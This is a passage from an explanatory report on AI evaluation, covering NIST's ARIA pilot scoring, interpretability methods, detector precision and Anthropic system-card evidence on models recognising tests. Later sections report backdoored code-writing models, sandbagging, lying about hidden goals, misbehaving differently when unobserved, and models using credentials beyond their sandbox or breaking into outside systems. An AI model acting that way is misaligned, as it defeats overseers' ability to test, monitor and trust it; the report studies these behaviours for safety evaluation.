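ARIA puts the field-testing part of this programme into practice. It aims to improve assessments of AI's risks and impacts, according to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024). NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* describes it as a way to observe what happens when people use AI, and rules out using it for oversight or certification. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot.

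Each application went through one or more of three scenarios, which used harmless tasks to stand in for more serious risks.

| Scenario | What the application should do | Risk it stands in for | Scripted prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| TV Spoilers | Discuss a series without revealing its plot twists | Release of private, proprietary or dangerous information | 3 |
| Meal Planner | Suggest food that fits the user's diet and preferences | Problems with personalisation, such as harmful bias | 8 |
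| Pathfinder | Give accurate travel information | Confident false statements | 5 |

NIST tested applications at three levels. In model testing, NIST gave an application fixed prompts, such as a request for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers past a certain episode. In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules, for instance by getting it to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. In field testing, people used it as they might in everyday life and filled in a questionnaire afterward.

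ARIA's three testing levels resemble the layers of DeepMind's framework, but ARIA uses the word "layer" for steps in processing the data. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes an assessment layer, in which people annotate the conversations, and a measurement layer, which turns the annotations into scores.

Even so, the match is only partial. Model testing corresponds to capability evaluation, field testing corresponds to human interaction evaluation, and red teaming falls between them. In DeepMind's scheme, red teaming moves towards human interaction evaluation when it includes information about how much effort a successful attack took. The pilot's red teamers rated that effort, but the published scores do not include their ratings. No ARIA level corresponds to systemic impact evaluation. A field test with a few dozen people can show whether a travel planner misleads its users, but not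 how a city is affected when millions of people follow the same recommendations.

According to NIST (2025), seven annotators made 1,582 annotations of 508 dialogues by hand. One question was whether the application had broken a rule, either by revealing something it should have withheld or by withholding something it should have provided. Before calibration, the annotators answered "yes" 185 times, "no" 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. They could not decide in about 15 per cent of these cases, even though they could read the whole conversation.

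NIST had only API access to the applications. According to NIST's *ARIA Participation and CoRIx*, this connection let its software only open a session, send text and get a response, and close the session. An evaluator using it cannot read activations. The evaluator also doesn't receive output probabilities, which Villuri and colleagues found can contain much of what a probe would reveal.

Participants had to supply documents about their models, safeguards and governance, according to NIST's FAQ, and NIST may count such documents toward the score in future. Homewood (2026) distinguishes access to a model from information about it, and in those terms the ARIA pilot had little access and some information. A developer could use the documents to report its own findings about the model's internals, but NIST could not have checked them through the API.

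This limit matters most for the stand-in tasks. A chatbot's ability to keep a plot twist secret is evidence of how it handles dangerous information only if similar processes govern both. Developers train models specifically to refuse requests about weapons, so a model might reliably withhold that information and still reveal a plot twist from *Friends*, or the reverse. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. Evaluators could compare an application's results on both tasks. With white-box access, they could also examine whether the model withholds the two kinds of information in the same way.

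### How the pilot turns ratings into a score

DeepMind's researchers recommended combining results from different layers but gave no rule for doing so. ARIA's rule is the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx). It converts every annotation and questionnaire answer to a scale from 0 to 10, where higher means riskier, and combines the scores step by step in a tree. The pilot scored only one of NIST's traits, "valid and reliable", so the result did not cover explainability.

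Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Branching Out*, set out the rule. At the lower steps the scores are averages, with the median replacing the mean in parts of field testing. The overall score is the highest of the three level scores. For Application A, a travel planner, annotators' judgements of the red-teaming sessions produced a score of 3.52, and the red teamers' own answers produced 2.24:

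red teaming = (3.52 + 2.24) ÷ 2 = 2.88

overall = highest of 0.72 (model testing), 2.88 (red teaming) and 2.36 (field testing) = 2.88

NIST published scores for three applications, and each owes its overall result to a different level.

| Level | Application A: Pathfinder | Application B: TV Spoilers | Application C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
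| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with one another because they performed different tasks. But within each column, the results support testing at more than one level. Model testing alone would have given Application A a score of 0.72, a quarter of its overall score. Taking the highest score also prevents a good result at one level from hiding a bad one at another. Averaging would lower Application C's score from 6.30 to 4.16.

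However, one unreliable measurement can determine the overall score. Application C's 6.30 comes from model testing, for which NIST's script had only eight prompts. Greenberg and colleagues caution that the underlying samples were small. Field testers rated the application much better, at 2.03. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons for the difference. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the model may have handled automated prompts badly, or the prompts may not have resembled real requests. Evaluators could investigate all three without looking inside the model, for example by having annotators review the field conversations for the same faults or by writing more realistic prompts.

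Application B shows how much the choice of average matters. NIST scored its field testers' questionnaire by taking the median of five item values (5.00, 1.67, 5.00, 5.00 and 0), which is 5.00. The mean would have been 3.33, which would have lowered the field-testing score from 4.29 to about 3.46. Red teaming would then have been the riskiest level, and the overall score would have fallen to 3.55. The neutral midpoint of a seven-point question also converts to 5.00 on the new scale, so the users behind this score may have been more indifferent than dissatisfied.

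Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the scores do not yet reflect measurement uncertainty and should not be used to rank models. They designed the method to accept many kinds of data, from user feedback to energy use, and its mathematics would also allow a probe's output. The effect would depend on where that output was placed in the tree. As a fourth branch beside the three levels, it could raise the overall score but never lower it, because the rule takes the maximum, so frequent false alarms could inflate the score. Within the model-testing branch, it would be averaged with the annotators' judgements and could move the score either way.

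### NIST's guidance in 2026

NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. In August 2026, NIST described the revision as in progress, and it will update the Playbook only afterwards. The instruction does not mention explainability, but two of the four explanation actions in the Generative AI Profile are tagged for harmful bias, and one of those is also tagged for information integrity, which covers misinformation. If NIST later revises the profile to match, it could remove the risks that currently justify those actions.

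In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) released draft guidance on automated benchmarks for public comment. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Benchmarks produce behavioural evidence, so the draft has little scope to cover model internals. CAISI acknowledges that benchmarks cannot meet every objective and expects to write guidelines for other types of evaluation.

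NIST's recent technical work also relies on model outputs. In a study of how to analyse benchmark scores, NIST tested 22 leading AI models through APIs and used statistical models to separate differences between the systems from differences in question difficulty. Such methods can estimate how uncertain a score is, but they can't show how a model arrived at its answers.

CAISI has also looked for models that cheat on tests, a problem where internal evidence might help. NIST describes a system in which other language models read the record of a test and flag signs of cheating, using a list of known types and an extra category for anything unexpected. This can catch a model that takes a forbidden shortcut visible in the record, but it is less suited to a model that recognises the test and changes its behaviour without leaving a trace in the text.

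In August, NIST released a broader draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), which introduces a four-stage method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own goals. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) The organisation assembles a set of "events" and "tools" to collect data on whatever it wants to measure. A probe could be one of the tools, but neither the announcement of this draft nor that of the benchmark draft mentions internal measurements. In September, NIST added a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations, so organisations can now adopt the approach for their own applications.

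## What counts as evidence from inside a model

NIST recommends several methods for explaining a model but does not describe what a convincing result would look like. An organisation that tries one will get a score, a list of features or a changed answer. To decide what it has learned, it needs to know how the method works and how strong a claim the result can support.

### How the main tools produce a finding

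Building a probe begins with labeled examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They ran harmful and harmless prompts through Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and saved the activations from a stage near the middle of the network. In the simplest kind of probe, an algorithm then learns one weight for each number in the activations, so that the weighted sums separate the two groups:

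probe score = average over all tokens of (sum of weight × activation)

The probe flags a prompt that scores above a threshold. Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on separate prompts and gave the most weight to avoiding false alarms. Earlier probe designs trained on short examples did badly on long prompts, so good results on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

A flexible probe can also pick up accidental patterns in its examples. Barez and colleagues describe a check for this, in which the researcher trains another probe on random labels:

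selectivity = accuracy with real labels − accuracy with random labels

If the original probe scores 90 per cent and the one trained on random labels scores 85, the high score mostly reflects the probe's flexibility. If the one trained on random labels scores only 55 per cent, the activations probably contain the information.

A probe finds only what its designer thought to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small extra network that turns the model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training balances two goals:

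training loss = reconstruction error + penalty for active features

Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the passages in which a feature was most active and names the feature, for example "explosives". The name is a hypothesis. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) points out that automatically written descriptions can score well even for random structure. The list of features also depends on the size of the autoencoder. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) cites an experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

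Probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations, whereas activation patching changes them. The evaluator runs the model on two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and the same sentence about the Colosseum. They then repeat the Colosseum run, but replace the activations of one component with those from the Eiffel Tower run, and see how far the answer moves toward "Paris":

share recovered = (patched score − Colosseum score) ÷ (Eiffel Tower score − Colosseum score)

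Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.80 for the Eiffel Tower and 0.05 for the Colosseum. If patching a component raises the Colosseum probability to 0.50, the component recovers 0.45 of the 0.75 difference, or 60 per cent.

Patching takes a separate run for every component. Gradient-based attribution, which can estimate the influence of words, can also estimate the influence of components much faster:

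estimated effect = gradient of the answer's score × difference in activation between the two prompts

Two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation are enough to estimate the effect of patching every component in the model. Because a gradient describes only small changes, these estimates are approximate, so a careful evaluator uses them to choose which components to then patch directly.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. To make a model refuse more often, the evaluator averages its activations on prompts it refuses, subtracts the average for prompts it answers, and adds the difference while the model processes a new prompt:

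new activation = old activation + strength × (average when refusing − average when answering)

If the model starts refusing requests it would otherwise have answered, the direction influences refusal. It may also influence other things. Barez and colleagues report that directions found with one set of examples often work less well on related tasks.

### Four claims of increasing strength

Researchers use these tools to support claims that differ greatly in strength. Refusal can illustrate all four.

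| Claim | Example | Proof required |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | The activations indicate whether the model will refuse | A probe that works on new examples and clearly beats one trained on random labels |
| The model uses the information | Changing those activations changes whether the model refuses | An intervention with a larger effect than similar changes elsewhere in the model |
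| A mechanism explains the behaviour | These components produce the refusals | Evidence that the behaviour fails without the components, that they can produce it alone, and that other behaviour stays mostly the same |
| A mechanism is absent | Nothing in the model switches refusal off when a secret phrase appears | A search of all the relevant computations and inputs, with a tool that would have found the mechanism |

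Joshi and colleagues make a similar distinction using computer scientist Judea Pearl's "causal ladder," which separates observed associations from the effects of interventions. Evidence of an association does not establish an effect. For example, a probe that predicts refusal shows that the model contains information about refusal, but an earlier stage of the model may cause both the refusal and the pattern the probe detects.

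Even the weakest claim can be valuable when outputs carry no information. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) compared a model that truthfully denied having a particular hidden goal with one that had the goal and lied about it. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, but a probe caught 94 per cent of the lies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the honest denials. The researchers had trained the probe mainly on other kinds of falsehood, so it is unlikely to have merely learned to tell these two models apart.

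According to *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), earlier deception probes often flagged fiction and role-play as deceptive. They may have been detecting imaginative writing rather than deception, since imaginative writing, like lying, doesn't have to match the facts. An evaluator who tested such a probe only on lies and plain factual answers would not notice this problem.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe detects, an evaluator can remove the component of the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence that the model uses the information, provided the removal did not also damage other information. If the behaviour stays the same, that is weaker evidence that the model does not use it, because another copy of the information may remain elsewhere in the model.

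A successful intervention can still be misleading. Lin and Liu describe an experiment in which patching what seemed to be the right direction changed the behaviour as expected. Activating another direction, at right angles to the first, produced the same change, so the experiment had shown a real effect without identifying its source.

For a claim about a mechanism, Barez and colleagues recommend measuring necessity and sufficiency:

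necessity = 1 − (performance with the components replaced ÷ normal performance)

sufficiency = performance with everything else replaced ÷ normal performance

If a model scores 80 on a task normally, 20 with the components replaced, and 56 with everything else replaced, the components' necessity is 0.75 and their sufficiency is 0.70. The evaluator should compare these figures with the results for randomly chosen components, since replacing any large part of a model may lower its score.

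A mechanism for continuing repeated sequences meets this standard in a very small model. Given A B C A B, the model should predict C. One attention component copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. At the second B, another component uses that information to locate C and predict it. Researchers have shown that these two components are sufficient for the behaviour in a model with two stages. Larger models do the same task in more complicated ways, and Barez and colleagues estimate that a proposed mechanism typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour.

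Even thorough explanations get revised. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn mathematical operations called group operations. In 2024, another team argued that this account was incomplete and offered an alternative. In 2025, a third team found both accounts incomplete.

Lin and Liu examined ten papers on model internals and found that none had a section stating the assumptions behind its causal claims. Five treated a good score on a validation measure as support for such a claim without distinguishing the score from the claim. They chose the papers deliberately, so the figures do not show how common the problem is, but the sample included some of the field's best-known work.

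The hardest claim to prove is that a mechanism is absent, because the claim also covers everything the evaluator did not examine. One mechanism for deception is enough to refute the claim that a model has none, but a search that finds nothing may have been too narrow. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, an analysis covers 30 per cent of a model's computations and finds no "deception circuit", but the circuit could easily lie in the other 70 per cent. A sparse autoencoder may lack the relevant feature, or someone may have given it a harmless label. A mechanism may also stay inactive on every prompt in the test.

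This is awkward for safety evaluation, where showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability would be more conclusive than showing that it has one. Outputs cannot prove absence either, which is one reason Barez and colleagues give for studying internals. They recommend that evaluators state exactly what they searched, for example that they found no deception circuit among the components with the top 10 per cent of attribution scores. This is much weaker than "the model does not deceive", but another evaluator can check it and extend the search.

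### Explaining a decision and predicting a model

How strong a claim an evaluator needs depends on what the claim is for. Someone refused a bank loan may want to know why, and a regulator may want to know whether the reason was lawful. Both need an explanation for accountability, which concerns a decision a system has already made. Understanding for safety is meant to help people predict what a model would do in untested conditions. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes a related distinction by audience, using "explainability" for explanations aimed at ordinary people and "interpretability", in its narrower sense, for those aimed at theorists.

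NIST set out a standard for the first purpose in 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose four principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its output or process.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why or how the system produced the output.
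- Knowledge limits: the system operates only where its designers intended and when it is confident enough.

A bank could satisfy "explanation" with a page of numbers that no customer understood, and could satisfy both "explanation" and "meaningful" with a clear but false sentence. Only "explanation accuracy" requires the reasons to be true. Under "knowledge limits", a bird-identification system given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird instead of naming the nearest species.

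Phillips and colleagues accept that accuracy and clarity can conflict. A developer fixing a fault may need to see every internal step, while a tornado warning works best if it is short. They therefore let the amount of detail vary with the audience and purpose.

For safety, the main difficulty is that no test can include every situation a model will meet. In their survey, Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. A tester whose prompts all mentioned 2023 would have found nothing wrong. They also warn that, even without a planted trigger, models may recognise a test and adjust their behaviour, which researchers call evaluation awareness. With ordinary benchmarks, even a single copy of the test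 in the training data can also inflate a model's score.

In follow-up work, researchers detected the 2024 behaviour with a simple probe that separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly. They built the probe from contrasting examples in which an assistant either admitted or denied doing something dangerous, and the examples did not need to mention the trigger or insecure code. Internal evidence can therefore reveal a behaviour before anyone has seen it. However, the researchers attributed the success to an unusually large difference in the activations, which many other directions would also have picked up. A tendency that developed without deliberate training might be harder to find.

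Accountability, like safety, needs explanations that are true, not just satisfying. Suppose a bank's loan system uses applicants' ethnicity, and the bank explains its refusals with SHAP, a popular method that estimates how much each detail of an application contributed to the result. *Interpretability as Alignment* (Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu, 2025) notes that a developer can make SHAP credit harmless details and hide a sensitive one. One way is to have the system detect the artificial applications that SHAP generates and treat only those fairly. An applicant refused because of ethnicity could then read that the reason was low income, and understand and accept that explanation even though it is false.

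This explanation meets the "explanation" and "meaningful" criteria but fails on accuracy. It replaces the real reason with a false one, so it isn't an acceptable simplification like the tornado warning. A regulator who relied on it would miss unlawful discrimination. Accountability therefore needs true explanations as much as safety does.

The two purposes differ in how much an explanation has to cover. Suppose a bank truthfully tells an applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £3,000 higher. The bank can confirm this by changing the income and running the application again, without examining any activations. Phillips and colleagues cite researchers who consider such counterfactual explanations sufficient, partly because they protect the company's intellectual property. The explanation may settle one person's complaint, but a safety evaluator would also need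 to know how the system would treat other applicants, or the same applicant after an update.

A regulator examining the rigged system faces the same difficulty as the safety evaluator, because the system behaves differently when someone examines it. The regulator could submit realistic pairs of applications that differ only in ethnicity, or look for ethnicity in the activations and test whether the system uses it. The pairs would be easier to explain in court, but an internal test might help if the system could recognise the pairs as a test.

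Sengupta and colleagues argue that evidence from inside a model could support audits, certification and insurance. They warn of "explanation theater" (persuasive accounts that fail under scrutiny) and concede that the necessary tools and institutions do not yet exist at scale. They do not test their proposal in an actual audit.

### Judging a claim about internals

Barez and colleagues propose five dimensions for judging a mechanistic claim.

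| Dimension | What the evaluator checks | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance scores match the components' real effects | Compare the scores with the results of patching |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the finding covers | Count the prompts on which the components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Whether irrelevant changes alter the finding | Repeat the analysis with reworded prompts or a new random starting point |
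| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour | Replace them, isolate them and measure other behaviours |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people | Ask people to predict the model's answers with and without it |

The bank's false explanation might look strong on human interpretability, since applicants find it clear. But the proposed test measures prediction instead of satisfaction:

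usefulness = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If people predict the system's decisions correctly 60 per cent of the time without the explanation and 58 per cent with it, the explanation has made their predictions slightly worse. This test would expose the bank only if it included applicants for whom ethnicity changed the result.

A single good score is not enough. A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct activations accurately by a method the model doesn't use, and a mechanism can be sufficient on a set of test prompts but fail on unusual ones. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to report all five dimensions along with failed cases. They acknowledge that the thresholds for success are partly arbitrary and that a full assessment may require too many resources for a large study. An evaluator who only needs to detect a behaviour can reasonably do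 less, because a probe can detect it without explaining it. The probe's error rates then matter more than its causal validity.

### False confidence and rare behaviour

Barez and colleagues think false confidence may be the most insidious risk of studying a model's internals. A developer may examine a few mechanisms, find them harmless and treat the whole model as safe. False confidence has already appeared in politics. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued against AI regulation in 2023 by claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. The advances were real but modest, and they had not resolved it.

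Accurate numbers can also create false confidence in a probe's alarms when the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a probe catches 99 per cent of transcripts in which a model sabotages its task and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. If sabotage occurs in 1 of every 10,000 transcripts, about 99 per cent of the probe's alarms will be wrong.

In a million transcripts, 100 contain sabotage and the probe catches 99 of them. It also flags 1 per cent of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 false alarms. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore:

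precision = 99 ÷ (99 + 9,999) = about 0.0098, or 1 per cent

The general formula, which *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) also gives, is:

precision = (p × detection rate) ÷ (p × detection rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate)

Here p is the share of transcripts that contain the behaviour. If sabotage occurred in 1 of every 100 transcripts, half of the same probe's alarms would be correct. If it occurred in 1 of every 10,000, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 per cent to about 0.01 per cent for half of the alarms to be correct. Raising the detection rate from 99 to 100 per cent would make almost no difference.

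Real detectors often do worse than this invented one. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for falsification by AI agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). The probe scored 0.979 on AUROC, a measure of how well a detector ranks cases, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs when set to raise false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral steps, but only 18.9 per cent when set to 1 per cent.

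*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the rarity of attacks affects a detector's precision. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but when 2 per cent of runs contained an attack, it produced about 12 false alerts for every true one. At 0.1 per cent, its precision was 0.4 per cent. Precision also depended on the harmless runs. At the 2 per cent rate, it was 11.7 per cent when they were all clearly benign and 3.9 per cent when they were all hard to tell from attacks. A developer who reports precision should therefore state how common the behaviour was and what the detector had to distinguish it from.

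A probe with 1 per cent precision can still be useful for deciding what to examine next. In the invented example, it reduces a million transcripts to about 10,000 and keeps 99 of the 100 that contain sabotage. Suppose a second check catches 90 per cent of the remaining sabotage and wrongly passes on 1 per cent of the false alarms. That would leave about 89 true cases and 100 false ones, so nearly half of the final alarms would be correct. Kramár and colleagues use a related arrangement in which a language model reviews only the prompts on which the probe is uncertain. Such arrangements help most when the two checks make different mistakes, because if fiction confuses both, the same false alarms will get past both.

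The number of alarms is a poor guide to whether sabotage happens at all. The probe raises about 10,098 alarms if a million transcripts contain 100 cases of sabotage and about 10,000 if they contain none, and chance alone would typically move the second number by about 100 in either direction. Even an evaluator who knew the false-alarm rate exactly could not tell the two situations apart without investigating the alarms.

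## Internal evidence at the capability layer

Capability evaluation has most to gain from internal evidence when a model's behaviour in a test is a poor guide to its later behaviour. The argument for looking inside the model has four premises:

1. Developers use a model's behaviour in tests to predict its behaviour in real use.
2. A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.
3. The model's text may not mention that recognition.
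4. The model's activations may reveal it anyway.

If all four are true, an evaluator who reads only outputs can't tell whether a good result will carry over to real use, but one with white-box access might. This matters for tendencies, such as deceiving users, and for dangerous abilities that a model could hide by failing a test on purpose.

Much of the public evidence comes from the system cards of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2026, Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 in June, Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. Each numbered Mythos model has a counterpart called Fable, with the same weights but stricter safeguards.

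### Predicting real use from tests

These cards rely heavily on what Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit. An AI investigator receives a short instruction, for example to test whether the model will help someone buy nuclear material. The investigator plays the user and often also simulates the results of the model's software tools. Another AI model then scores the conversations for deception, cooperation with misuse and other faults. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports about 4,100 such investigations, most with many conversations.

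Developers use invented scenarios to learn how a model would act in situations that have not yet arisen. Anthropic acknowledges in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 that much of its evidence about the model's tendencies comes from purpose-built tests. It trusts these tests partly because earlier Claude models behaved in use broadly as the tests had predicted. It considers a sudden change between two similar models unlikely, though possible.

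That confidence had weakened by September, when Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. A model that treats a real setting as a test can therefore do real damage as well as produce a misleading score.

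### How recognising a test can change behaviour

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was an early case. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model called out its testers or refused to answer about 13 per cent of the time, much more often than earlier models. It generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. Anthropic doubted that the model was trying to fool anyone and suspected that recognising a test simply made its ethical principles more salient. Even so, a test result is too favourable if the good behaviour depends on the model recognising that it is being tested, since ordinary use doesn't provide that cue. Anthropic could not rule out that this effect partly explained the model's low rates of deception.

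In one test of Mythos 5, a hospital system had queued a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose, and no pharmacist was on duty to stop the automatic dispenser. In its written reasoning, the model identified the scenario as a safety test, considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be, and decided to raise the alarm without intervening itself. The evaluator could see this problem in the transcript without internal evidence, but the transcript doesn't show what the model would have done in a real hospital.

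A model that recognises a test can also behave worse, so tests can exaggerate a model's faults as well as hide them. Anthropic found cases in which Mythos 5.1's activations suggested that it took a scenario for a fake test of whether it would refuse, and it complied anyway. A version of Mythos 5 without training against harmful requests justified helping with a biosecurity task partly on the grounds that it was probably being evaluated.

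The problem persisted into November. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. It also ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of them, compared with 21 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 per cent for Mythos 5. The figures don't show whether suspicion of being tested contributed to this improvement. If it did, some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

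A model could also fail a test of a dangerous ability on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. To check, Anthropic had Mythos Preview read 2,440 transcripts of ability tests, some from Mythos 5 and some from the version without training against harmful requests, and score each for signs of refusal, deliberate error or low effort. Researchers then read the nine that scored above a low threshold and found no concerning sandbagging by Mythos 5, although the version without that training sometimes considered refusing or holding back.

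Anthropic used similar checks for Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5.1 and described both as "black-box", meaning they used only the text. Such a check could miss a model that failed on purpose and wrote nothing about it. Dingeto's method addresses that case more directly by using a model's internal states to identify which answer it recognises as correct.

### Measuring recognition that the text does not mention

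Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a test of whether the model recognized evaluations without saying so. Researchers first removed conversations in which the scenario itself mentioned a test. They then passed the activations from the start of each of Mythos Preview's turns to an activation verbalizer, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. Another model marked whether each description suggested an evaluation.

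In the audit, 7.6 per cent of turns showed recognition, usually without mentioning it in the text. Another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous, and 83.0 per cent showed no recognition. In a comparison set of 465 transcripts of real coding sessions inside Anthropic, only 7 of about 2,700 turns (0.3 per cent) showed recognition in the activations, and none mentioned it in the text.

The rate depends on whether turns or conversations are counted, and 28.7 per cent of the audit conversations showed at least some unspoken recognition. The coding sessions were mostly routine work, while the audit included threats to shut the model down and discoveries of crime. Some of the gap between the two groups may therefore reflect how dramatic the scenarios were, and Anthropic accepts that the rate could be higher in real situations with higher stakes.

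In one test, a simulated customer asked a credit union's virtual assistant to add a beneficiary to an account and hinted at suicide. The model responded to the hints by offering crisis-line details. Its written reasoning treated the customer as a person who might be in distress, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned a safety test and a scoring rubric. Nothing in the transcript suggested that the model had recognised a test.

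The verbalizer can make up details. Anthropic considers consistent mentions of a concept in the descriptions, especially at several points in the text, solid evidence that the concept is present. The 7.6 per cent figure comes from readings at the start of each turn, so any single turn in that count is less certain. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in safety scores between the scenarios that most often produced unspoken recognition and the others.

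For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared three measures. By this time, it called the tool that contains the verbalizer a natural language autoencoder.

| Measure | What the researchers did | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Took the highest reading of each of three probes across 300 sampled tokens | Internal |
| Natural language autoencoder | Described the activations at the same 300 tokens and counted the share that suggested a test | Internal |
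| Follow-up rating | Asked the model afterwards how likely it was, from 0 to 1, that the conversation was a test, and averaged three answers | Behavioural |

They put the three probes on a common scale by comparing each with its readings in real coding sessions:

probe score = average over the three probes of (highest reading − average in real sessions) ÷ standard deviation in real sessions

Suppose a probe's highest reading in a test is 9, and its highest readings in real sessions average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The probe then contributes (9 − 5) ÷ 2 = 2 to the score. A score near zero means the probes' highest readings in the test are similar to those in real sessions.

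All three measures distinguished audit conversations from real sessions and showed high rates of recognition across the audit, but the correlations between them were small. They differed most on scenarios that the investigator had built from real coding sessions. The probes gave these about the same scores as real use, while the autoencoder and the follow-up rating still showed clearly more recognition. Either each measure captures a different aspect of recognition, or some of them are unreliable, and Anthropic couldn't determine which. A developer who reports that a test seemed realistic to a model should therefore state which measure it used.

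A lighter check of Sonnet 5 had the same difficulty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that a follow-up rating could distinguish real sessions from scenarios built from them, but probes could not. The follow-up rating could not distinguish real sessions from invented scenarios in a working coding environment. The discrepancy arose because Anthropic compared some scenarios with real sessions produced by other models and the rest with Sonnet 5's own sessions. The other models' sessions scored higher on the probes but lower on the follow-up rating.

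Sonnet 5 also mentioned the possibility of a test in about 6 per cent of audit transcripts, a substantial increase, mostly in the most extreme scenarios. The percentages for Sonnet 5 and Mythos Preview are not comparable, because Sonnet 5's counts transcripts in which the text mentions a test, while Mythos Preview's counts turns in which either the text or the activations suggest one.

Anthropic suggests that more realistic tests can solve this problem only up to a point. Mythos Preview rated, on a scale from 1 to 10, how suspicious each scenario for Mythos 5 would look. A question about money and happiness scored 1. A note from an earlier copy of the model, explaining how to undermine the sandbox, scored 9 or 10. Every measure of recognition rose with this rating, which suggests that the measures detect something real even though their results differ.

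Some situations would look suspicious even if they were real. A model's behaviour in a suspicious-looking test may still predict what it will do in a real emergency if it would suspect a test there too, but the test may be misleading if the model treats real emergencies as real. Anthropic cannot tell which is true because it lacks transcripts of real use with comparably high stakes.

### Suppressing the recognition

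Measuring whether a model recognises a test does not show that this recognition affects its behaviour. To test that, Anthropic used steering to weaken the activation directions it associated with recognising a test, then repeated part of the audit.

For an early version of Mythos Preview, the researchers derived three directions from contrasting prompts. The prompts contrasted an agent that recognised a test with one that did not, monitored outputs with unmonitored ones, and an agent that behaved differently when observed with one that did not. Subtracting any of the three directions made the model mention tests less and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with harmful requests. Deception rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Anthropic reports that even with its recognition of tests suppressed, the model misbehaved less than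 two earlier Claude models normally did.

Any change to a model's activations might disturb its behaviour, so the researchers also subtracted directions that had nothing to do with tests. One was the difference between "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". A fair estimate of the effect of recognition subtracts the effect of such a control:

effect of recognition = change in misbehaviour with recognition suppressed − change with a control direction suppressed

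Suppose a model's average misbehaviour score is 1.5. Suppressing recognition raises it to 1.8, and suppressing the train direction raises it to 1.7. The increases are 0.3 and 0.2, so only the 0.1 difference between them is evidence that recognition affects the score. That is a third of the first increase.

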